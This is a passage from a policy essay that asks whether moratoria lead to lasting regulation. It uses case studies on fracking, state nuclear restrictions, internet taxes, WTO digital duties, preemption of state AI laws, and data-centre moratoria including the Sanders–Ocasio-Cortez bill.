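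An earlier offer might not have worked either, because hardly anyone was losing money because of the ban. Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, had announced in 2019 that it would not put face matching in its cameras for the time being. Police departments lost a possible tool but no revenue. Supporters of restrictions also disagreed about whether any police use was acceptable, which made it harder to find a majority for rules.

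### Cryptocurrency mining in New York

Bitcoin miners earn new coins by having computers make huge numbers of guesses at a puzzle. This method, called proof of work, uses a lot of electricity, and some companies run their own power plants to supply it. In November 2022, Governor Hochul signed a two-year moratorium on new and renewed air permits for fossil-fuel plants that power this kind of mining on site. She said she supported the bitcoin industry and, according to the public broadcaster WSKG, pointed out that miners could still use hydro, wind or solar power.

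The law also required the state's environmental agency to study the industry's energy use, emissions and water use. The environmental law group Earthjustice complained in *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024) that the study was due in November 2023 and still unfinished a year later. The moratorium expired on November 22, 2024, with no rules on mining to replace it. The agency published a draft of the study in 2025, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025).

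Unlike the same agency's slow review of fracking, the late mining study did not prolong the moratorium, because the moratorium had a fixed end date. A 2025 bill in the New York State Senate would have the moratorium run until one year after the study is complete, so the agency could extend it by taking longer to finish the study.

The moratorium did affect one dispute. Greenidge Generation runs thousands of bitcoin-mining computers at a gas-fired former coal plant in the Finger Lakes. In June 2022, five months before the moratorium began, the state refused to renew the plant's air permit because it found the plant inconsistent with the state's 2019 climate law. A later decision upholding the refusal cited the moratorium and the required study as further support, according to Earthjustice's *Another Decision Upholds Denial of Cryptominer Greenidge Generation’s Air Permit*. But *New York judge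 rejects state efforts to shutter bitcoin mine* (Offenhartz 2024) reports that in November 2024, about a week before the moratorium expired, a court rejected the state's effort to close the plant. New York's strongest leverage over Greenidge was the climate law, which predated the moratorium.

### Fracking in England

England has had two fracking moratoria, and the first fits the price of reentry argument well. In 2011, the fracking company Cuadrilla stopped work near Blackpool after setting off small earthquakes. The government let fracking resume in December 2012 under new controls, including a rule that a company had to stop if it caused a tremor of magnitude 0.5, which is too weak for people to feel. Cuadrilla started again in 2018 at another site in Lancashire and repeatedly had to stop because of that rule.

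In August 2019 fracking at the site caused a magnitude 2.9 tremor, strong enough for people to feel. The government announced the second moratorium that November, weeks before a general election, and said it would last until there was compelling new evidence that fracking was safe. This time it offered no new controls for companies to accept.

Gas prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine, and in September 2022 Prime Minister Liz Truss's government lifted England's fracking moratorium. The government argued that it was "appropriate to pursue all means" of increasing British oil and gas production (Keating, *Government moves to lift fracking ban in England*). Truss promised that fracking would go ahead only with local support, but her government never settled how a company would prove that support. Many Conservative MPs opposed fracking in their constituencies. Rishi Sunak replaced Truss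 in October and restored the moratorium within days.

Ministers could lift and restore the fracking moratorium so quickly because it was a policy on how they would decide applications, not a law. The evidence also supported Sunak's decision to restore it. Bob Ward of the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics notes that the British Geological Survey had just reported that fracking could cause earthquakes strong enough to damage buildings. The industry was not pressing hard to return, either. Chris Cornelius, the geologist who founded Cuadrilla, dismissed Truss's support as a "political gesture" and saw no chance of fracking in Britain in the near term, according to Oil & Gas 360.

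The second moratorium now looks more likely to become a ban than a licensing system. In October 2025 the Labour government announced legislation to end new onshore oil and gas licences in England. According to Envirotec (2025), a future government would then need an act of Parliament to resume licensing, an obstacle for Reform UK, which wants to bring fracking back. In a June 2026 answer, a minister confirmed that the measure will be part of the Energy Independence Bill and that the moratorium remains in effect in the meantime (Parallel Parliament, *Fracking*, 2026).

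Campaigners want the UK government to go further because the moratorium covers only fracking that uses large volumes of fluid. Friends of the Earth's *Tell the government* cites a plan for low-volume fracking in North Yorkshire that opponents narrowly stopped. In a January 2026 response to a petition, the government promised only to keep low-volume fracking under review (*Government revised response*, 2026).

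### Sixteen states that restricted nuclear plants

Estimating how often moratoria last or end in new rules requires a complete list of cases, not single examples, and American state restrictions on new nuclear plants come close to providing one. The US Department of Energy's *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium?* (2024) counts 16 states that have restricted nuclear power since the 1970s, but the number depends on the definition. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *What is a Nuclear Power Plant Construction Moratorium?* (2026) counts 14. Lovell's memo to Wisconsin legislators, *State Laws Limiting the Construction of New Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), covers 20, including some that only limit which costs a utility can pass on to customers.

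The table uses the department's 16 states. Most of the conditions come from Lovell's memo, and some of the starting years are approximate.

| State | Began | What had to happen before construction | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 1973 | State finds the waste disposal method safe | Repealed 2026 |
| Rhode Island | 1974 | Legislature approves | In force |
| Vermont | 1975 | Legislature approves | In force |
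| California | 1976 | Federal government approves a disposal technology | In force |
| Hawaii | 1978 | Two thirds of each legislative chamber approve | In force |
| Montana | 1978 | Voters approve; state finds waste cannot escape | Repealed 2021 |
| Connecticut | 1979 | Federal government approves a disposal technology | Partly lifted from 2022 |
| Maine | About 1980 | Voters approve; a waste facility is operating | In force |
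| Oregon | 1980 | Voters approve; a repository has a licence | In force |
| Massachusetts | 1982 | Voters approve; a disposal facility is operating | In force |
| Wisconsin | 1983 | A disposal facility is available; the plant saves customers money | Repealed 2016 |
| Kentucky | 1984 | Federal government approves a disposal technology | Repealed 2017 |
| New York | 1986 | None: a ban covering Long Island's power authority | In force there |
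| Illinois | 1987 | Federal approval of a disposal technology, or a state law | Small reactors allowed 2023; repealed 2026 |
| Minnesota | 1994 | None: an outright ban | In force |
| West Virginia | 1996 | A disposal facility has run for two years; the plant is affordable | Repealed 2022 |

Eight of the 16 states still have statewide restrictions, and Connecticut and New York have partial ones, so 63% still restrict nuclear construction at least in part. The other six have repealed their restrictions. *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's main lobby group, gives the same breakdown.

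The median restriction has lasted about 45 years, counting up to 2026 for those still in force. This figure understates their eventual length because ten are still at least partly in force. The six states that repealed their restrictions each took at least 26 years to do so.

These figures support the claim that moratoria persist much more than the claim that they lead to new regulation. Illinois comes closest to fitting the "price of reentry" argument. Its 2023 law allowed reactors of up to 300 megawatts and ordered officials to write rules for them on decommissioning, environmental monitoring and emergency planning. In the other states that repealed their moratoria, legislators mainly removed or loosened a condition.

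States ended their restrictions even though the federal government had not solved the waste problem, and the United States still has no permanent repository for spent fuel. New Jersey's old law required a disposal standard that the state now says no plant could meet, so the legislature changed the law to accept safe storage that complies with federal rules, according to World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear*.

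Politics and demand for electricity explain the repeals better. Repeal attempts in five states failed in 2009 and more failed in 2010, according to a statement by opponents of nuclear power on PR Newswire (2010). Since then, data centres have pushed up demand, and states want carbon-free power. *Democratic governors turn to nuclear power as response to energy crunch* (Tomich, 2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 46% of Democrats favoured nuclear energy in 2025, up from 34% in 2016. It also quotes the political scientist Barry Rabe, who thinks federal money helps explain the governors' interest.

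The change is incomplete. NEPM's *Power moves and penny pinches* (2026) reports that Massachusetts officials are still pushing to repeal the law that voters approved in 1982. Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause* reports that the chair of the New York Senate's energy committee plans to propose a two-year moratorium, though Hochul wants 5 gigawatts of new nuclear power in the state.

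The restrictions probably lasted partly because few companies wanted to build reactors, which gave legislators little reason to repeal them. States without moratoria were hardly adding reactors either. The Department of Energy describes the two that Georgia finished in 2023 and 2024 as the first newly built U.S. reactors in more than 30 years. Kentucky still had no nuclear plant nine years after repealing its moratorium. State moratoria are therefore a poor explanation for the long plateau in American nuclear power.

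#### California's waste condition and the Supreme Court

In 1976, Californians voted down an initiative that would have severely restricted nuclear power, and the legislature passed a milder law the same year. The law bars new plants until the state's Energy Commission finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste. The commission must report its finding to the legislature, which has 100 legislative days to reject it. A parallel section covers plants whose spent fuel needs reprocessing (chemical treatment to recover usable material). According to the text reproduced in Brilliant Maps' *9 States Currently Ban All New Nuclear Power Stations In Their State*, that section exempts the reactors at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre by name.

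Two utilities sued, arguing that Congress had left nuclear safety to the federal government. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court agreed that a state could not block nuclear construction over radiation concerns. But states had always decided whether they needed a power plant and whether it was worth the cost. California argued that without a place to send spent fuel, storage could fill up and force reactors to close, which made their cost unpredictable. The Court accepted that this reason was economic and upheld the law.

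The utilities had a plausible case that California's real concern was safety. The justices declined to look for a hidden motive, partly because legislators vote for the same law for different reasons, and partly because the state could have stopped new plants on economic grounds anyway.

The ruling made the usual bargain, reentry in exchange for regulation, impossible. California could still block reactor construction, but it had very little leverage to extract terms from the industry. It could not readmit reactors under its own radiation safety rules, because only the federal government could write such rules. A utility also could not meet the waste condition by spending more, since that too depended on the federal government.

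### Rules that came without a moratorium

In autumn 1937, an American company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, that contained a poisonous solvent. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The government seized the elixir but did not stop the rest of the industry from selling drugs. Congress had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933, and in June 1938 it passed one that required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

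Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, led to the next major change. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence. In October 1962, Congress required companies to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe. It also required them to wait for the agency's approval before selling a new drug. Under the 1938 law, they could start selling one if the agency raised no objection within a set time, normally 60 days.

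Congress also applied the effectiveness test to drugs that had entered the market since 1938. Companies kept selling most of them while experts reviewed the evidence, and the review eventually found about a thousand products ineffective. The industry therefore accepted one of the strictest licensing systems in the economy without having been shut out of the market. A supporter of the "price of reentry" argument could fairly say that each new drug now faces a small moratorium until the FDA approves it, but Congress created that default with an ordinary law and did not need a general moratorium first.

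Britain regulated embryo research without first halting it, whereas the American block on IVF research funding left private clinics lightly regulated. In 1984, a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that Britain license embryo research and forbid it after 14 days of development. While Parliament debated, a voluntary body set up by medical organisations supervised the research from 1985.

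In 1990 Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, which created a permanent authority to license embryo research and IVF clinics, public and private, and made unlicensed research a crime. Britain therefore got the stricter regime without having stopped the research. The threat of a ban may still have mattered. A bill to ban embryo research won strong support in an early House of Commons vote in 1985 but ran out of time, and scientists who feared a ban had good reason to welcome licensing.

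The European Union passed its AI Act without first pausing the technology. The Commission proposed the act in April 2021, almost two years before the open letter calling for a six-month pause, and companies kept releasing models while legislators negotiated. The act, which became law in 2024, bans some uses of AI, sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, and places duties on developers of general-purpose models. The companies wanted to keep selling in a large market, so the EU had leverage over them without shutting them out first.

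All of these laws followed alarm about a technology, and so did many moratoria, so it is easy to credit a moratorium with rules that the alarm would have produced anyway. Suppose 20 industries each suffer a disaster, and governments halt ten of them. Eight of the halted industries get a new regulator, and so do seven of the ten that kept operating. Someone who studied only the moratoria would find that 80% were followed by lasting regulation, but the halts would have raised that rate by at most ten percentage points. Even that difference might come from the severity of the disasters, because governments are more likely to halt an industry after the worst ones.

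### The moratoria that people forget

Biometric Update wrote that California's facial recognition ban "quietly ended". Few people research a moratorium that ends this way, without creating a regulator, while historians of the FDA or of Britain's embryo authority have a reason to look up how each began. A list of famous moratoria will therefore overrepresent those that ended in new rules.

A list of moratoria in force today has a different bias, towards those that last. Suppose a country adopts ten one-year moratoria and one 50-year moratorium every year. After 50 years, ten short ones and 50 long ones will be in force at any time. The long ones will make up 83% of the list but only 9% of those adopted. The nuclear group may have some of this bias too, since a state that restricted reactors for a year or two in the 1970s could easily be missing from it.

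The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looks for technologies that someone could have gained a lot from pursuing but did not pursue because of harm to others or ethical concerns. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from case studies of nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. The group's list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, puts the value forgone by not using geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

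The collection can be used to rebut the claim that people never hold back from a valuable technology, because one good counterexample is enough. It can also suggest which circumstances make restraint more likely. But it can't show how often restraint succeeds, because it includes only cases in which somebody held back. It is even less useful as evidence about the price of reentry, because many of the people who held back were never under a moratorium, and if nobody resumed a technology, there are no terms of return to examine.

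A better test would start with every moratorium adopted in a given place and period, regardless of how it ended. Researchers would record the condition for lifting each one, follow it for several years after it ended, and compare the resulting rules with those in similar places that never stopped the activity. Bommarito's inventory of American local moratoria could be the starting list, since it includes ones that lapsed and ones that officials rescinded. Researchers would also need a matching list of counties that faced the same kinds of project and let developers build.

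## Moratoria on regulation itself

A moratorium can also stop a government from acting. Since the 1990s, technology companies have asked Congress to keep states from taxing or regulating them for a few years, and trade negotiators have agreed to temporarily hold off on customs duties on downloads. In these cases the companies gain from the delay, and governments have to bargain to get their powers back.

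### Taxes on internet access

In the late 1990s, several states began applying their sales or telephone taxes to the monthly fee people paid to go online. Internet providers such as America Online wanted Congress to stop this before it spread, while associations of governors, mayors and state legislators wanted to keep the power to tax. Congress sided mostly with the providers in October 1998, when it passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act. The act barred new state and local taxes on internet access for three years, along with taxes that singled out online sales or applied twice to the same sale.

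Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act and Federal Preemption* (2021) quotes a Senate report that said the moratorium would "facilitate the development of a fair and uniform taxing scheme". The Act created a 19-member commission to study the question, including governors and executives from America Online, AT&T and Time Warner. The commission reported in 2000 without the two-thirds majority it needed to make formal recommendations. Congress never wrote the uniform scheme, but it renewed the moratorium eight times, according to Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016).

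| Year | New end date | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | October 2001 | 13 states could keep taxes they already collected |
| 2001 | November 1, 2003 | Nothing |
| 2004 | November 1, 2007 | Moratorium covered broadband over phone lines; states could tax internet phone calls |
| 2007 | November 1, 2014 | States that had repealed an access tax could not bring it back |
| 2014 (two laws) | December 11, 2014, then October 1, 2015 | Nothing |
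| 2015 (three laws) | December 11, 2015, December 22, 2015, then October 1, 2016 | Nothing |
| 2016 | None (permanent) | Remaining state taxes had to end by June 30, 2020 |

The expiry dates gave the states some leverage. In September 2003 the House passed a permanent version of the moratorium, which opponents said could eventually cost states up to $9 billion a year, according to InternetNews' *Think Tank*. Two former governors in the Senate, Lamar Alexander of Tennessee and Thomas Carper of Delaware, led the opposition, and the moratorium lapsed that November. Congress took 13 months to agree on a compromise. Phone and cable companies got the moratorium extended to broadband, and the states got another expiry date and the right to tax internet phone calls.

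The states' last chance to bargain came over a different tax, the sales tax. Since 1992 the Supreme Court had barred states from making retailers collect sales tax unless they had a physical presence in the state, so online shops often charged none. The two issues were legally separate, but senators who wanted to change that rule saw the expiring moratorium as a way to do it. In 2014 they proposed a bill that would have extended the moratorium for ten years and let states require these retailers to collect sales tax, but it failed. In February 2016 they dropped their objections to the permanent ban after Senate Majority Leader Mitch McConnell promised them a vote on sales tax later that year. The vote never took place, and the states got the power through a Supreme Court ruling in 2018.

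By 2016 only seven states still taxed internet access. Together they gave up about $563 million a year. *Congress Should End, Not Extend, the Ban on State and Local Taxation*, a paper arguing against the ban by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, estimates that the other states lost potential revenue they had never collected, perhaps as much as $6.5 billion a year including local governments. The estimate assumes that every state and locality would apply its full sales tax.

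The persistence claim fits this moratorium well, since a three-year pause meant to make room for a national scheme became a permanent ban without such a scheme. Opposition also shrank. Six of the 13 states had stopped taxing access, and the 2007 law barred those that had already repealed their taxes from reinstating them. Most households were used to untaxed internet bills, and a member of Congress who let the moratorium expire risked being blamed for a new tax.

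### Customs duties on downloads

In May 1998, members of the World Trade Organization made a similar promise to "continue their current practice" of not charging customs duties on electronic transmissions, without defining the term. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) explains that some developing countries thought the promise covered only the signal that carries a film, while the United States and others thought it covered the film too. The promise cost little at first because few products crossed borders online.

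Renewal required consensus at ministerial conferences, held roughly every two years, so any member could block it. The moratorium lapsed after the 1999 Seattle and 2003 Cancún conferences, but only because those meetings collapsed over other issues, and members later restored it.

Governments soon began asking for concessions in exchange for renewing the moratorium. In 2009 some tied renewal to another moratorium, on intellectual-property complaints against countries that had not broken any rule, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WTO to Extend Moratoriums on Non-Violation Cases, E-Commerce Taxes* (2009). In 2022 India, Indonesia, South Africa and others threatened to block renewal because they were worried about losing tariff revenue and the chance to protect their own digital companies. Members renewed the moratorium but gave it its first fixed expiry date and promised talks on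 its scope. South Centre's *Unpacking the WTO MC13 Decision on the Work Programme on Electronic Commerce* (2024) reports that India and Indonesia then wanted the moratorium to end in 2024, while 58 members wanted it to continue. The decision that year renewed it until March 2026 at the latest and did not mention a further extension.

At the conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, the United States wanted to make the moratorium permanent and Brazil wanted to extend it by two years. Negotiators drafted a compromise extension of more than four years. Brazil offered four years with a review halfway through, according to The Korea Herald's *WTO talks deadlock after Brazil blocks e-commerce deal*, but this did not win support. Diplomats said Brazil was also protesting the lack of progress on agriculture, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *WTO talks in Yaounde ends in failure with no significant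 deals* (2026). The moratorium expired on March 30.

USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) says that Brazil and Turkey blocked a deal that 164 members accepted. Delegates who spoke anonymously to Third World Network, an advocacy group, blamed the failure on American insistence on a permanent ban. Either way, the members disagreed mostly about how long the ban should last. A government that expects to want these duties in ten years has good reason to accept a two-year ban and refuse a permanent one.

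Brazil's veto had little practical effect. To charge a duty on a download, a customs officer would have to decide its value, where it came from and when it entered the country, and no member has ever charged such a duty. Indonesia created a tariff category for software and other digital goods but set the rate at zero. Conditions after the moratorium expired were therefore almost the same as under it, apart from the uncertainty for business.

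The United States could also bypass Brazil by making agreements with other members. In May it and 18 others agreed not to charge the duties among themselves, according to The Nation Thailand's *WTO members agree e-commerce duty pact after moratorium lapses*, and Jose counts 23 by the end of the month. She also cites an analysis of American trade deals with nine partners, several of whom promised never to charge the duties. The United States had sought such digital commitments by threatening higher tariffs on other goods. Turkey has since dropped its objection to a temporary extension, but Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that another meeting failed to restore the moratorium.

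### State laws on AI

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI. Consumer protection, civil rights and other general laws would still have applied, as long as they treated AI like comparable technologies. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said the pause would give Congress time to write a national standard. State legislators had introduced most of the roughly 1,000 AI bills that appeared in the first five months of that year, and companies did not want to comply with 50 different sets of rules.

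Opponents doubted that the national standard would ever arrive, and charged that the moratorium would remove state protections and put nothing in their place. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a guide that mostly favours the proposal, reply that existing laws would still protect people. They cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act as a case in which Congress overrode the states without creating a new regime. They consider this a success because the internet flourished, but overriding the states without a replacement is what opponents feared.

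The Senate first tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, so that a state could keep its AI laws if it gave up a share of the funds. On June 29 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on child safety and the use of people's voices and likenesses, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day, saying that Congress should pass its own protections before it blocked the states'. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

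President Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025, created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress to override state AI laws it considered too burdensome. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) describes the framework as a half-dozen principles, including protecting children and containing electricity costs. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, objected that the framework lacked "strong accountability for AI companies".

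Colorado weakened its AI law that May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The federal pressure may have contributed to the change, but Governor Jared Polis had his own doubts about the law and had supported the ten-year moratorium in 2025.

#### A freeze with rules attached

In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, though states could still regulate how people use it. In return, the largest developers would face federal audits and disclosure rules. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the audits, the disclosure rules and the broadest limits on states would expire together unless Congress renewed them.

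Under that design, companies would want to renew the limits on states and supporters of regulation would want to renew the audits, so neither side could let the law lapse without losing something it wanted. The ten-year moratorium contained nothing that supporters of regulation would want to renew.

The bill that followed, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from adding duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed a federal minimum, which would favour the states more by keeping stricter state laws and overriding weaker ones. States could then keep regulating while Congress deliberated, so this would hardly be a moratorium. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that her outline doesn't specify who would decide which laws are stricter.

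Congress had passed no law overriding state AI rules by the end of November 2026. Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections, and Trahan may advance her version without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Delay probably helps the states. "The longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", said Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). Collingridge made much the same point about controlling technologies.

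### Two pauses and one set of arguments

Many people who want to stop the states from regulating AI oppose stopping AI itself, and the reverse is just as common. In a 2026 op-ed with Koopman, Kevin Frazier complained that nobody had designed the governance regime that a six-month AI pause was supposed to allow time for. The ten-year moratorium on state laws, which he and Thierer largely defended in a 2025 guide, had no federal regime attached either. He can answer that existing laws are good enough, but then the states were being asked to do without a national standard rather than wait for one.

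The AI Now Institute is inconsistent in the opposite direction. Its co-director, Amba Kak, testified against the state-law moratorium in May 2025, but the institute now recommends the Sanders bill, which would stop data-centre construction until Congress legislates. If Congress is too slow for the states to wait for, it is also too slow for the construction industry. Exowatt's warning that a construction moratorium would have no realistic way out rests on the same record of congressional inaction that made people distrust the ten-year freeze on state laws. Unlike the Sanders bill, the House proposal for that freeze had an end date, but so did the Internet Tax Freedom Act, whose moratorium later became permanent.

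#### What happens if Congress does nothing

The comparison fails because an AI pause and a moratorium on state laws have different reversion points, the policies that apply if Congress does not act. Deadlock hurts companies during a pause that only a law can lift, but during a moratorium on state laws they can keep operating under existing general laws and oppose anything stricter. In the agenda-setter model, each side tries to choose the default that makes delay hurt its opponents.

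Suppose state AI rules cost a company $8 million a year, and a federal law replacing them would cost $5 million. While the states are free to regulate, the company has a reason to support the federal law, which would save it $3 million a year. Once Congress has blocked the state rules, the company pays nothing, and the same law would cost it $5 million a year.

The length of the moratorium also matters. Over 15 years, the federal law would cost the company $75 million. If the company blocked that law and the state rules returned, they would cost it $40 million after a ten-year moratorium, $80 million after a five-year one and $96 million after a three-year one. A company that expected only one chance at a federal law would oppose it under the House's ten-year moratorium and narrowly support it under the Senate's five-year compromise. If it expected the same offer again, it would do best to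 wait until the moratorium was about to end.

This favours Blackburn's order, in which Congress agrees on a national rule before blocking state laws. Supporters of AI regulation have leverage mainly because companies want a single national rule, and a moratorium on state laws gives up that leverage before Congress has agreed on one.

#### Who pays for the delay

An AI pause would cost developers, their investors and their customers money from the first day, and the developers, at least, are well organised to fight it. Stopping state laws would mainly harm the people those laws would have protected, such as job applicants rejected by a faulty screening program. Most of them would never know that a law might have helped. A moratorium on regulation might therefore last longer than one on an industry.

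But state officials also lose power under such a moratorium, and they lobby hard to keep that power. They helped defeat the AI moratorium in 2025 and kept the internet tax moratorium temporary for 17 years. They were less successful once only seven states had money at stake.

A mistaken moratorium on internet taxes is also easy to correct. A state that has to wait three years loses three years of revenue but can start collecting in the fourth. Many supporters of an AI pause believe that an advanced system could kill a great many people, which no later law could undo. To them, the tax precedent is nearly irrelevant, and a ten-year moratorium on safety rules is far more dangerous than one on development.

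Delaying AI development can also cause irreversible harm. If AI would have led to a cure for a disease, patients who die during a pause lose years they could have lived, which is why Bostrom's models count waiting as a harm. State AI laws also vary greatly in the harms they could prevent. A rule requiring companies to tell customers that they are talking to a chatbot can wait a few years without disaster. The argument from irreversible harm is therefore a much stronger reason to exempt laws on catastrophic risks from a moratorium than to exempt every state law.

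## Moratoria on data centres

Most American data-centre moratoria are too recent for anyone to know how they will end. Singapore, the Amsterdam area and Ireland stopped new data centres earlier and have since set terms for reopening, so their "price of reentry" can be measured.

### Singapore, Amsterdam and Dublin

In 2019 Singapore's government stopped providing land for new data centres. By 2020 data centres were using about 7% of the country's electricity. The government lifted the moratorium in January 2022 and that July invited companies to bid for 60 megawatts of new capacity. It received more than 20 bids and in 2023 awarded about 80 megawatts to four of the bidders. The reopening was narrow, since Singapore already had more than 1,000 megawatts of data centres.

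The winners also had to meet a limit on power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total electricity a data centre uses divided by the amount that reaches its computers. The first round's limit was 1.3, which meant that cooling and other overheads could add at most 30% to the computers' own consumption. A second round, which opened in December 2025, has a stricter limit and requires green energy.

Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving data centres in July 2019 and spent a year writing a policy. Amsterdam then allowed them only in designated areas, with a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of no more than 1.2 and a cap on their total power. In 2025 the city said it would allow no more until at least 2030 because the electricity grid was full. The national government blocked new data centres of the largest size for nine months in 2022, then permanently barred them from all but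 two northern municipalities.

Ireland had a de facto moratorium. Data centres' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024. The energy regulator considered a formal moratorium in 2021 but chose criteria for judging applications instead. EirGrid, which runs the transmission grid, then indicated that it did not expect to connect new data centres around Dublin before 2028. In December 2025 the regulator adopted a new connection policy that requires large data centres to provide their own power supply.

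| Place | Capacity allowed | Highest PUE | Power the company must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, first round | About 80 megawatts | 1.3 | No fixed share |
| Singapore, second round | At least 200 megawatts | 1.25 | At least half from green sources |
| Amsterdam, from 2020 | About 670 megavolt-amperes (close to megawatts) through 2030 | 1.2 | None |
| Ireland, from December 2025 | No fixed total | None | Generators or storage to match its full demand; after six years, 80% of yearly use from new Irish renewables |

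These cases fit the price of reentry argument better than most of the older ones, since companies could build again only on stricter terms. But all three governments were short of electricity and would have had to ration it somehow. Singapore's government also owns most of the country's land, so it could have attached conditions to leases without a moratorium. In Ireland, the 2021 criteria already directed grid operators to consider whether an applicant could generate its own power. The moratorium probably made that condition easier to impose, because by 2025 a Dublin developer's alternative was no connection.

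Singapore's moratorium also benefited owners of existing data centres. Fewer than 2% of the country's data-centre spaces were vacant by 2022, and owners could charge some of the highest rents in the world. The neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor went from about 10 megawatts of data centres in 2021 to several hundred within three years. Cheap land and power would have drawn some of that business anyway, but Johor was also an obvious alternative for companies shut out of Singapore.

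### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Senator Sanders introduced his bill on March 25, 2026, and Representative Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24. Under the text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, construction could not start or continue until Congress had passed one or more laws ensuring that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
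- workers share in the economic gains, through policies that prevent AI from displacing them and spread AI companies' wealth among the public;
- new data centres do not raise utility bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, they create union jobs, and the communities affected can reject them.

One of those laws would also have to state expressly that the moratorium was over.

The moratorium proposed by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez is the clearest written form of the price of reentry argument, because adopting lasting rules is the condition for lifting it. Most moratoria leave the later rules to a study or a negotiation. The five European governments that blocked GM crops in 1999 did set conditions, but they asked for labels and record-keeping on the same products they were blocking. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, by contrast, would stop data centre construction to get a licensing system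 for software and a new distribution of wealth.

Some of the conditions are so broad that no law is certain to meet them. Congress can tax AI companies and send people the money, but it cannot ensure that nobody loses a job to AI. A data centre that runs entirely on renewable power still needs concrete and steel, whose production emits carbon dioxide. Opponents could argue for years about whether a proposed law met the conditions.

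The requirement for an express termination would stop a company from arguing in court that some modest AI law had met the conditions and ended the moratorium by implication. It would also prevent Congress from ending the moratorium by accident, since Congress would have to add the termination clause even if it enacted everything on the list.

#### What the missing expiry date would do

The bill has no end date, so the moratorium would continue if Congress did nothing. Lifting it would take a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. Any 41 senators could therefore keep construction stopped, even if most of Congress and the public wanted it to resume.

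But the conditions for lifting the moratorium would not bind a later Congress, which could lift it with a single sentence and enact none of them. They would have force only if a president or 41 senators refused to lift the moratorium until the conditions were enacted. If 60 senators and the president preferred unregulated data centres to none, the industry could return without meeting any conditions, as in the earlier salmon example when the chair is an ally of the industry.

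#### Provisions that go beyond new construction

The bill covers upgrades to existing data centres too. Its definition of a data centre includes server racks, so replacing old chips with new ones might count as an upgrade. Companies with existing sites would still be better off than those with none, but their advantage would shrink as their equipment aged. The bill also covers smaller sites than many reports suggest. The 20-megawatt threshold applies to data centres with powerful racks or liquid cooling. Any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale" qualifies whatever its size, and the bill does not define "at scale".

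Another section would ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without laws comparable to the ones on the list. Hardly any country has such laws, so the ban would be nearly worldwide immediately. It has no expiry date, and the clause that ends the moratorium applies only to construction. Congress could therefore let construction resume in the United States and leave the export ban in place as lasting regulation, without anyone having negotiated it.

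The sponsors say the measure would gain time. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office calls it a "temporary prohibition" in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). But Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says it would enact "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). That phrase partly supports Koopman and Frazier's charge that the bill attempts to pause AI itself, although they were wrong if they meant that the sponsors had no terms for ending the pause.

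### Congress after the November 2026 elections

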